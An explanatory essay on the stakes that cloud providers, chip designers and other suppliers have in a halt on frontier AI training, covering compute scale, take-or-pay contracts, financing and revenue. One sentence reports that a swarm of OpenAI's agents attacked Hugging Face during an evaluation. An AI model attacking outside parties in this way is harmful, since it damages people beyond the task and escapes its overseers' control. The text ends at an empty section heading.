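# Cloud providers, chip makers, sovereign AI programmes and military demand as obstacles to halting frontier model training

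## What would a halt stop, and who supplies the computing?

An AI model gains its abilities through training, a long computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the numbers inside the model until its answers improve. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability reached so far, and only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers and politicians, and in 2026 the heads of some of these companies, have called for this work to slow or stop because they fear that the systems will become too capable for people to control. A halt means a binding stop to training runs above a stated size or capability. People could keep using existing models.

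A halt would hurt others besides the laboratories. The laboratories get their computing power, or compute, from cloud companies, which buy chips from designers, which depend on a very small number of factories. Several governments are building AI capacity of their own, and armed forces want it too. How much each would lose, and so how hard it would fight a halt, depends a good deal on exactly what the rule forbids.

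### Training, inference and four different rules

A frontier training run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a very large dataset. This is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Further training then teaches the model to obey instructions and carry out tasks. The other use of compute is inference, which means running the finished model for its users. Vipra and West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, a primer for the AI Now Institute, point out that a single answer costs very little but that hundreds of millions of answers can cost more than the training did. They cite one large cloud provider's estimate that its business customers spent 3 to 4.5 per cent of their compute budgets on training and 4 to 4.5 per cent on inference. Those figures are old and describe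 ordinary business customers, not frontier laboratories. The same chips can do both jobs, so a data centre with no training to do may still be able to sell inference.

Training and inference overlap. In part of modern training, a model attempts a task many times and is adjusted according to the results, and each attempt is inference. Training also involves more than the final run. Vipra and West put the final run of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at around $50 million and the total at more than $100 million because of the earlier trial and error. A rule that counts only single large runs would not cover most of these experiments.

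Public argument tends to confuse a halt with three other measures. One is a slowdown, which its supporters also call pacing. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the difference in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where two competing firms each choose a speed of development between zero and one. A firm at one is racing and a firm at zero is pausing, while pacing means, roughly, that the leading firm stays close to what safety research can handle. If capabilities have already run ahead of safety, the risk of disaster in the model persists even when both firms pause, because the existing AI models are still there.

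A ban on new data centres differs from a halt on training because training could continue on chips already installed. One bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. This could be worse than a halt on training for a cloud company with half-finished sites, but it would be milder for a laboratory with plenty of capacity under contract.

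Existing models can also be shut down, which happened on a small scale in June 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic had to suspend both models entirely for several weeks to comply (Fortune, 2026). In a September post that appears in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen called for OpenAI to withdraw GPT-6 Astra from public use if it could not guarantee the model's safety. A company under such an order loses paying customers immediately, whereas a halt on training would block its future products but let it keep earning from current ones.

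### From lithography machine to laboratory

Most of the companies with a stake in a halt are involved at some stage in the life of an AI chip. The first is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares one of these machines to a school bus in size, and puts its weight at 200 tons and its price in the hundreds of millions of dollars. ASML's most important customer for them is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips.

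TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, usually Nvidia's. Nvidia owns no chip factory; it designs the processor, orders it from TSMC and sells the finished product. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the memory that can supply the processor with data fast enough. TSMC or a contractor then mounts the processor and memory side by side on one base, a step known as advanced packaging. One finished product is Nvidia's H100, which the If Anyone Builds It essay prices at about $30,000 as of mid-2025.

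Manufacturers such as Foxconn build the chips into servers, commonly eight to a machine, and the servers go into a data centre. A hundred thousand H100s would cost about $3 billion at that price, excluding the building and electricity. Each chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so the site needs as much electricity as a small city. Its owner may be a hyperscaler (Amazon, Microsoft or Google) or a neocloud, a newer company that borrows to build. Vipra and West report that CoreWeave, a neocloud, raised $2.3 billion in 2023 with its H100s as collateral. Finally, a laboratory rents the machines under contract, often for years ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Google relies less on other companies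 because it designs chips, owns data centres and trains frontier models itself.

Few laboratories could do without this supply chain. Vipra and West calculate that training a large model on chips from an older manufacturing generation would cost at least 33 times as much as training it on the newest. The If Anyone Builds It essay estimates that a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the supply chain, and concludes that governments could stop the production of AI chips by watching a small number of suppliers. That seems technically right, but it also means that a halt would need the cooperation, or at least the obedience, of the few companies that earn most from continued growth. Vipra and West argued in 2023 that cloud companies that have invested so much in hardware have strong incentives to keep AI development large in scale.

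### How much computing a run takes

Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations they perform. An H100 can perform just under 10^15 of these a second at the precision common in training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so 40 per cent of that maximum is a reasonable estimate. That gives about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, or about 3.4 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days.

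Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and training Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, according to outside estimates.

| Run | Total FLOP | H100 chip-days | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty ceiling | 10^24 | 29,000 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | 590,000 | 2 months | 6 days |
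| Grok 3 (estimate) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 13.5 million | 3.7 years | 4.5 months |

The table's chip counts are in H100-equivalents. OpenAI trained GPT-4 before the H100 was generally available, and Nvidia has since brought out faster chips, so the actual chips were or would be different. The conversion also assumes that 10,000 chips work together as efficiently as 100,000, which is only approximately true. Even so, the table shows the rough scale. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, well below the 2023 frontier, and a company with 100,000 H100s could cross it within hours.

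A ceiling in FLOP is easier to check than a ceiling in capability. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds, and how long they ran, can work out the largest training run that was possible there, but nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. However, better algorithms get more out of each operation, so the same number of FLOP can train a more capable model every year. The ceiling would have to come down over time to keep capability at the same level.

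### Who asks for what

In 2023 more than 1,000 scientists and industry figures signed a letter calling on laboratories to stop training frontier models for at least six months, but it led to no binding measures. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, cites the letter in presenting the data-centre bill.

According to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the letter does not call for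 a stop or a pause. The letter also does not say when development should be slowed.

In September Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A pause had made little sense in 2023, he wrote, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of the day. He now thought that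 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

A second essay in November turned this into an outline for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its most concrete rule, that a company must wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, with an exception for safety work. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, but he gives no figures. The effect on the supply chain would be mild, since laboratories would go on buying compute, though perhaps less urgently. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supports limits on chip sales to China, which would cause the chip designers' clearest loss.

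Others want development stopped. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. The bill has little chance in the current Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The If Anyone Builds It essay proposes the broadest halt. It argues that because nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins, a safe rule has to stop AI research and development almost entirely, including the production of new AI chips and the publication of better algorithms. Under such a rule, ASML, TSMC and Nvidia would by design lose a large part of their business.

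### The case against slowing down

Most opponents of a halt start from rivalry between countries. They argue that whoever has the best AI will have the stronger economy and army, so a country that slows down alone hands both to its competitor. In their view, the world then gets the same technology a little later, from people it has less reason to trust. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump added an economic argument, saying he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

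On this view, delay would also harm people. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his own father died of an illness for which a cure came a few years later. This is one of his reasons for rejecting a full stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and careful people can build AI safely.

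A third complaint concerns motive. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who expect government intervention to protect the leading firms and their profits. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's reported filing for a stock-market listing and its June report on self-improving AI came within days of each other. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto also quotes, called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. So Washington and Beijing each think a slowdown would help the other.

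Rivalry is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that binds both sides and lets each check the other. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. According to Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused as well, and Amodei had said in February that he favoured trying to slow down on similar terms. The arguments from lost benefits and from motive would still apply to a halt that everyone kept.

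### Prevent, weaken or break

A company or government that stands to lose from a halt can try to prevent the agreement. This is the easiest course while no agreement exists, because opponents only have to keep things as they are. A government can decline to negotiate. A chip designer can lobby against restrictions, as Nvidia does, and a cloud company can warn legislators that their districts would lose investment.

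If some agreement looks likely anyway, the same parties can try to shape its terms. Raising the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would sound like a technical adjustment, but it would permit a training run about twice the size of Grok 3. Exemptions for military work or for contracts already signed could have a similar effect. Not every such request is meant to weaken the halt. If a cloud company asks to keep its inference business, a halt on training would allow that anyway.

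The remaining possibility is to break the agreement, openly or in secret, or to help someone else do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two profit-seeking firms always race when the danger of disaster is low. At intermediate levels either racing or pacing can sustain itself, and when the danger is high enough, only pacing can. But if each firm can hide its progress for a while, cheating becomes more attractive, because the cheat can build a longer lead before its rival responds. The model leaves out the supplier, who sells more when both firms race and may be able to help one of them hide its progress.

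Not every actor has all of these options. ASML trains no frontier models and could break a halt only by delivering or servicing machines in violation of its terms. A cloud company can lobby against a halt, and might later break it by renting idle chips to a customer who wants to keep training. A state with its own data centres has the widest choice, since it can refuse to sign, hold out for an exemption, or sign and train in secret.

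## What would cloud providers lose?

A cloud company usually wants a customer to sign a take-or-pay contract before it builds a data centre. The customer then pays for the capacity it reserves, even if it doesn't use it. If a laboratory reserves $1 billion of computing a year for five years and a halt leaves it with work for only 40 per cent of the machines, it still owes $1 billion every year. Laboratories accept these terms because chips are scarce and short-term capacity costs more.

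Much of the computing that Anthropic has ordered comes on these terms. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in a draft of its prospectus for potential investors. Reuters saw the draft in September 2026, and CNA published its report as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic's contract with Amazon has a similar clause.

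### Borrowing against a contract

The cloud company uses the signed contract to borrow from banks and bond investors to pay for the building and the chips, then repays the loan with interest from the customer's payments. This lets a young company build far more than its own sales would support. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nscale, a London neocloud founded in 2024, had $103.4 billion of take-or-pay contracts at the end of August. Only $2.6 billion of that was active, and Nscale's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $33 million. Anyone who lends to Nscale is relying mostly on its two largest customers, Anthropic and Microsoft, to pay.

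Chips can be financed with a separate loan. In October 2026 three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from the chip designer Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which summarises a Fortune report, puts the deal at $63 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom covers any shortfall below 72.5 per cent of the amount outstanding. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding, that threshold would be $29 billion. If the equipment then sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. The most Broadcom could have to pay is about $43 billion.

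A halt would make a low resale price more likely because other laboratories would stop buying chips for training at the same time. The equipment consists of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considers them harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them.

Broadcom faces a further risk because, under a separate agreement, Anthropic may cover some of its rent with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. The interest rises from 9 to 13 per cent if Anthropic does not meet certain revenue conditions. A halt that hurt Anthropic's sales could therefore leave Broadcom with less cash and more debt owed by a weaker customer.

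### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic put its total committed spending at about $900.9 billion in an amended prospectus of 10 November, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Six weeks earlier, Reuters had reported $518 billion. Most of the difference comes from new contracts and a different way of counting.

The $518 billion covered six partners: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The commitments to the first four that Anthropic could not easily escape came to $414 billion, or about 80 per cent of the total. By the public filing of 26 October, the SpaceX, Microsoft and Google contracts had grown by about $53 billion. Anthropic had also listed $86 billion for the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, and had reserved TPUs for 2028 to 2031 at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. With these additions, *Anthropic’s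 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the total at $782 billion to $807 billion.

The November total excludes arrangements without a fixed price, which Anthropic separately estimated at $150 billion to $175 billion, but includes $451.2 billion of future payments on leases that had not yet begun on 30 September. Some of those leases allow termination or depend on the landlord obtaining finance and permits, so Anthropic might not have to pay the full $900.9 billion. AIStockWire's list of computing contracts, which excludes data-centre leases, totals $671.5 billion, of which $441.7 billion is non-cancelable.

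The payments due in the next year are a better guide to the effect of a halt than the total. Second-hand reports of the amended filing put the payments due within twelve months at $70.7 billion, about 87 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion. That revenue figure is a projection. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), the company multiplies usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. Anthropic booked $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $67 billion, less than the payments due.

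Anthropic's commitments look harder to meet in later years. About half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). After the first year's $70.7 billion, that leaves roughly $380 billion for a little over three years, or about $117 billion a year. Anthropic signed these contracts expecting rapid growth. If a halt froze its revenue at $81 billion, the commitments alone would soon exceed that revenue.

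Halting training would not end any of these payments. It would probably not bankrupt Anthropic at once, since the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September and then raised $81 billion in its public offering. Its suppliers would have reason to worry about the third or fourth year, especially because lenders might cut the credit lines before then.

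### OpenAI and the companies that depend on it

OpenAI earns less than Anthropic but has promised its suppliers more, with $730.4 billion of computing contracts on AIStockWire's list. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, gives a figure of around $750 billion. It also reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook.

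In late September, a figure of about $70 billion circulated for OpenAI's sales, but the Financial Times reported on 8 October that OpenAI had told investors the number was approaching $50 billion. Cape Fear Advisors relay the explanation that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI does not, so investors had raised OpenAI's figure to make the two comparable. The $70 billion is therefore fairer to compare with Anthropic's $81 billion, but the lower figure is better for judging whether OpenAI can pay its bills, because the partners keep part of the difference.

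On that lower figure, OpenAI has promised to pay more than 14 times its annual revenue. Its contracts run for five to eight years, so even payments spread evenly would come to between $91 billion and $146 billion a year. OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet but must keep raising money. The Financial Times had earlier reported that OpenAI expected to use up nearly $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030, according to 杨 in *报道：OpenAI年化经常性收入逼近700亿美元，甲骨文股价一度涨超8%*. Investors fund OpenAI largely because they expect better models and higher sales. A halt would weaken both expectations and make the next funding round harder, which would hurt OpenAI's suppliers even if every contract stayed in force.

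How much a halt would hurt cloud providers depends on their other business. A German analysis for investors, *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), compares OpenAI's contracts with each supplier's backlog of signed but undelivered orders. The last column shows how far the supplier's share price fell on 4 December, after the report of OpenAI's missed target.

| Supplier | OpenAI contracts, up to | Share of supplier's backlog | Share price on 4 December |
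|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | 45% | −9.4% |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | 37% | −3.7% |
| Amazon | $138 billion | 24% | −1.7% |
| CoreWeave | $22 billion | 17% | −12.2% |

Many of the sums are ceilings, and the suppliers do not publish how much of their backlog comes from OpenAI, so the percentages are upper estimates. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft set minimums, but its deals with SpaceX and Nscale are also "up to" amounts. A supplier with a contractual minimum can count on that money as long as its customer is solvent. If the contract sets only a ceiling, the customer may be able to order less after a halt without breaching it.

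The share of backlog also understates CoreWeave's exposure, because the company sells computing to Meta as well, and a halt would apply to Meta's frontier training too. Microsoft has the same problem on a larger scale. Observer points out that selling to both Anthropic and OpenAI strengthens Microsoft's position whichever of them pulls ahead. A halt, however, would affect both customers at once.

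### Who pays after a government order?

A laboratory that could no longer train would look for a way out of its contracts. A termination clause lists the events that let a party leave. A force majeure clause excuses a party when something outside its control prevents it from doing what it promised, and a change-of-law clause settles who carries the cost of a new rule. Tom's Hardware describes the terms in Anthropic's October filing contract by contract:

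| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Only on default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | If Google commits a material breach and does not repair it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | If Amazon commits a material breach and does not repair it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | On the same terms, or for capacity that Microsoft does not deliver |
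| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | If Nscale misses delivery or availability targets or commits an unrepaired breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure its site in time; otherwise after a breach or late delivery |

No entry lists a government order to stop training as a reason to leave. A halt would not put Google in breach, since Google would still be offering the machines. A force majeure clause probably wouldn't release Anthropic either, because such clauses usually apply when performance becomes impossible, and a halt on training would prevent neither delivery nor payment. Anthropic could also still use the machines to serve customers. A change-of-law clause might help it more, depending on the wording. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of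 OpenAI contracts, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could cancel them.

SpaceX is in the weakest position on paper. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, but once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, Anthropic can stop after 90 days. If Anthropic no longer needed training capacity, it would very likely drop this contract first, and SpaceX would have to find another customer for the machines.

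The laboratory and its shareholders would bear the first losses from a training halt. Its suppliers and their lenders would lose money only if the laboratory ran out of money or persuaded them to accept less. They might accept less quite early, because a cloud company whose largest customer is close to default may prefer a longer contract at a lower price to a claim in bankruptcy court.

If the government instead banned new data centres, the first loss would fall on their developers. Sites would open late or never, and some contracts let the customer leave when that happens, which would leave the developer with its debts but no tenant. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, notes that Anthropic can leave its contract with Nscale if the neocloud misses its financing or delivery deadlines.

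A law could also override the contracts, for example by suspending minimum payments during the halt. That would protect the laboratories at the cloud companies' expense and give those companies far more reason to fight the law.

### Supplier, investor and rival

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines and also develop AI models. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI. Anthropic told investors that these overlapping roles create incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

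A cloud company could lose more from a halt as an investor than as a supplier. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, so Microsoft's stake is worth about $340 billion on paper. That is more than the $250 billion OpenAI has promised to spend on Microsoft's cloud over several years. The stake's value depends on future models and customers, so it could drop on the day a government announced a halt, whereas the cloud payments might continue for years.

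Some of the money that cloud providers invest in AI developers comes back to them as rent for computing. Google could provide up to $20 billion of financing to Anthropic and Amazon up to $15 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). An Amazon credit line for Anthropic becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon thus lends Anthropic money, Anthropic spends money on Amazon's machines, and Amazon's order book grows. This helps both companies while Anthropic is growing. After a halt, Amazon might have to lend more to a customer with worse prospects or let one of its largest contracts fail.

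A halt could directly block most of Amazon's investment in OpenAI. Amazon agreed in February to invest $50 billion, but Jacobs, in *OpenAI lands record $110 billion investment backed by Nvidia, Amazon, and SoftBank*, reports that $35 billion of this depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or developing artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. An effective halt would rule out the second option, and OpenAI has postponed its listing.

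A cloud provider that also trains its own models might benefit from a halt in some ways. Google would have to stop training too, but its large income from other products would let it wait out a halt more easily than a laboratory that rents computing from its competitors. Anthropic already warns investors that cloud companies may favour their own models in price or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A laboratory short of money during a halt would be more vulnerable to such treatment. A cloud company with a strong model of its own may therefore oppose a halt less firmly than its contracts suggest, while one that is behind would want time to catch up before the halt begins.

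### Could the machines earn money without training?

Cloud companies would lose much less if inference could fill the machines that training left idle. Anthropic's accounts give some evidence that it could. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company spent at most 27 per cent of its computing budget on serving customers and at least 66 per cent on training, research and its own internal use. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply. If half of that 66 per cent went to serving customers, the computing available to them would more than double.

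Anthropic's business is also profitable before research costs. Of each dollar of revenue in that period, it kept about 85 cents after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after marketing and partner fees as well. A halt would cut research spending or redirect it to serving paying customers, which could leave the company with more cash in the first year than it would otherwise have. OpenAI, too, is already planning for heavy inference, and has committed to 3 gigawatts of Nvidia systems for inference and 2 gigawatts for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*.

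Demand at today's prices may not be enough to use all the idle machines. If every laboratory offered its idle machines to customers in the same month, prices would fall, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already cut prices on some models. Customers can also leave easily. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reports that five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers have no long-term contract. Anthropic charges by the month or by use, but commits to buying computing for a decade at a time.

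OpenAI's sales rose sharply after it released GPT-6 in September and then levelled off, largely because customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2. This suggests that growth depends on each new model being clearly better than the last, which would make it risky to rely on existing models. But OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic, whose newer models may have attracted some of its customers. If a halt bound every laboratory, no rival could release a better model, so customers would have less reason to leave. If only one country stopped, its laboratories would still have the same costs while foreign competitors improved their models.

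Inference could probably keep much of the existing capacity in use, especially in a worldwide halt. It is much less likely to fill the capacity that the laboratories have ordered for 2028 and later, because they ordered it expecting their business to be several times larger.

For the clouds, though, a halt would also remove some future costs. Nebius, another neocloud, says its planned 5 gigawatts of data centres need about $250 billion, and it has raised only around a fifth of that. SB Energy, which is mostly owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank and builds for OpenAI, needs $174 billion and has not yet completed a data centre. If a halt came before these companies bought the chips and built the data centres, they could avoid spending much of this money. Hyperscalers would also save money. Each now builds partly because it expects the others to, so a rule that slowed them all would let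 each spend less without losing customers to the rest.

Many of the planned data centres may never open, even without a halt. The research firm Bernstein estimated in October that only about 35 per cent of planned US projects were credible. Cloud companies might never receive a good deal of the contracted income they would cite against a halt.

### The rich clouds and the indebted ones

Cloud companies responded differently to a shock of this kind in late 2026. When the lower figure for OpenAI's revenue appeared on 8 October, CoreWeave's shares fell 8 per cent during the day and Oracle's 6 per cent. That same month, CoreWeave lost almost a quarter of its market value in one week, and one of its bonds fell so far that traders treated it as distressed debt, with a serious risk of default. A $1.1 billion bond for a data-centre site in Virginia lost about 5 per cent of its value within three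 weeks of its sale. SB Energy and the Nvidia-backed developer Firmus delayed or shelved their stock-market listings.

Other companies accepted worse terms. Cipher, a former cryptocurrency miner, got more time to deliver a data centre in Texas but had to promise to cover the first $359 million of cost overruns. The changes required about $750 million of additional equity. In November there were further fears about funding and overcapacity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. OpenAI had first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by December it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

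No government had ordered a halt to training during these months. Higher interest rates, late construction and local opposition all contributed to the falls, so the falls do not measure what a halt would do, but they do show which providers are more vulnerable. The news on 4 December concerned a single customer that missed its target by about 20 per cent, and CoreWeave fell more than three times as far as Microsoft, although OpenAI makes up a much smaller part of CoreWeave's backlog than of Microsoft's. The German analysis attributes this to CoreWeave's debt and enormous investment plans.

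A hyperscaler can survive a bad year in AI because its other businesses pay for the buildings and chips. Microsoft and Amazon would lose growth and part of the value of their investments, but they could wait, move machines to other customers and perhaps buy a failed competitor's equipment cheaply. A neocloud pays interest every quarter out of rent from a few customers, and it needs new loans to finish the sites it has promised. If lenders refuse those loans after a halt, it misses its delivery dates, its customers gain the right to leave, and the remaining contracts no longer cover its existing debt. It could fail within months, before the laboratories it supplies ran out of money.

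Oracle is somewhere between the two. It has an established software business, but its debts including leases were about $167 billion, and its credit rating is one step above junk, the grade at which many investors may no longer hold a company's bonds. Its backlog of $664 billion is almost ten times its annual revenue. In September Reuters reported that Oracle might delay or leave a data-centre project for OpenAI that involved about $20 billion of financing. Because Oracle depends so heavily on one customer, a halt could raise its borrowing costs well before that customer missed a payment.

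Hyperscalers have the money and the lobbyists, but they could live with a halt that still allowed inference. Neoclouds are more vulnerable and have less influence of their own, but banks, bond funds and suppliers share their losses. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, has noted that supplier guarantees may protect a single lender while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. A finance ministry might therefore resist a halt, or ask for a slow one, to protect lenders rather than AI. A neocloud close to default would also be more tempted than any hyperscaler to rent out idle chips for secret training.

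## What would chip designers lose?

Much of the money that cloud companies borrow ends up with Nvidia. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, twice the figure a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or 93 per cent of the revenue.

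Hyperscalers paid $60.1 billion of that. The other $47.5 billion came from a group that includes neoclouds and industrial companies. Sales to this group nearly tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers grew by 71 per cent. Nvidia's growth therefore depends increasingly on customers that lenders could cut off soon after a halt. Nvidia also sells each chip once and then needs a buyer for the next one, while a cloud company has years of rent under contract.

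### How much of the demand is training?

Nvidia does not regularly publish how its sales divide between training and inference. When NVIDIA (2025) reported results last November, its chief executive Jensen Huang said only that demand for both was "growing exponentially". In February 2024 the company estimated that inference had accounted for about 40 per cent of data-centre revenue over the previous year, which left up to 60 per cent for training. Inference's share has probably grown since then, because far more people now use AI models. OpenAI, a frontier laboratory, plans to use 2 gigawatts of its Nvidia systems for training and 3 for inference, which implies a training share of 40 per cent. A halt on frontier training would not affect the many other Nvidia customers that train only small models or none.

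A reasonable estimate is therefore that 20 to 60 per cent of data-centre sales depend on frontier training. The low end assumes that about half of Nvidia's sales go to buyers who split their computing between frontier training and other work as OpenAI does, and that the rest go to buyers who do no frontier training. The high end counts all sales outside Nvidia's old estimate for inference as frontier training, which is surely too much.

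| Frontier training's share of data-centre sales | Quarterly revenue lost | Total revenue left | Nearest past quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $21.5 billion | $94.3 billion | May to July 2026 ($96.2 billion) |
| 60% | $64.6 billion | $51.3 billion | May to July 2025 ($46.7 billion) |

A training-only halt would return Nvidia's quarterly sales to their level of about three months earlier in the low case and a little over a year earlier in the high case. Nvidia was extremely profitable in both quarters.

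However, the table leaves out the chips that customers already own. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, half of them for training, and needs 50,000 more each year to keep up with demand for inference. After a halt, it can move the 50,000 training chips to inference and buy nothing for a year. Nvidia then loses the inference order as well as the training order, so its sales in the first year could fall by much more than the share that came from training. Sales for inference would recover once the former training chips were fully used.

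Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity from its own suppliers also rose, from $119 billion in April to $390 billion in October, mostly because of long-term memory contracts in the latest quarter. It expects to take $203 billion of this in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its next gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products, to be 71 to 72 per cent. At that margin, $203 billion of supplies would go into roughly $700 billion of products, while Nvidia's sales currently run at about $463 billion a year. If a halt merely stopped sales growing, Nvidia would have about $70 billion more supplies than it needed that year, and in the 60 per cent case the surplus would be about $145 billion. These figures are rough, since Nvidia could hold some parts in stock and other chip makers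 would want some of the memory, but Nvidia still has as much reason as any cloud company to worry about a sudden stop.

A ban on new data centres could hurt Nvidia more than a halt on training would. Most new chips need a new building with its own power supply, so Nvidia would mainly be selling replacements for older chips at existing sites, however much inference the law allowed.

### Nvidia as a financier

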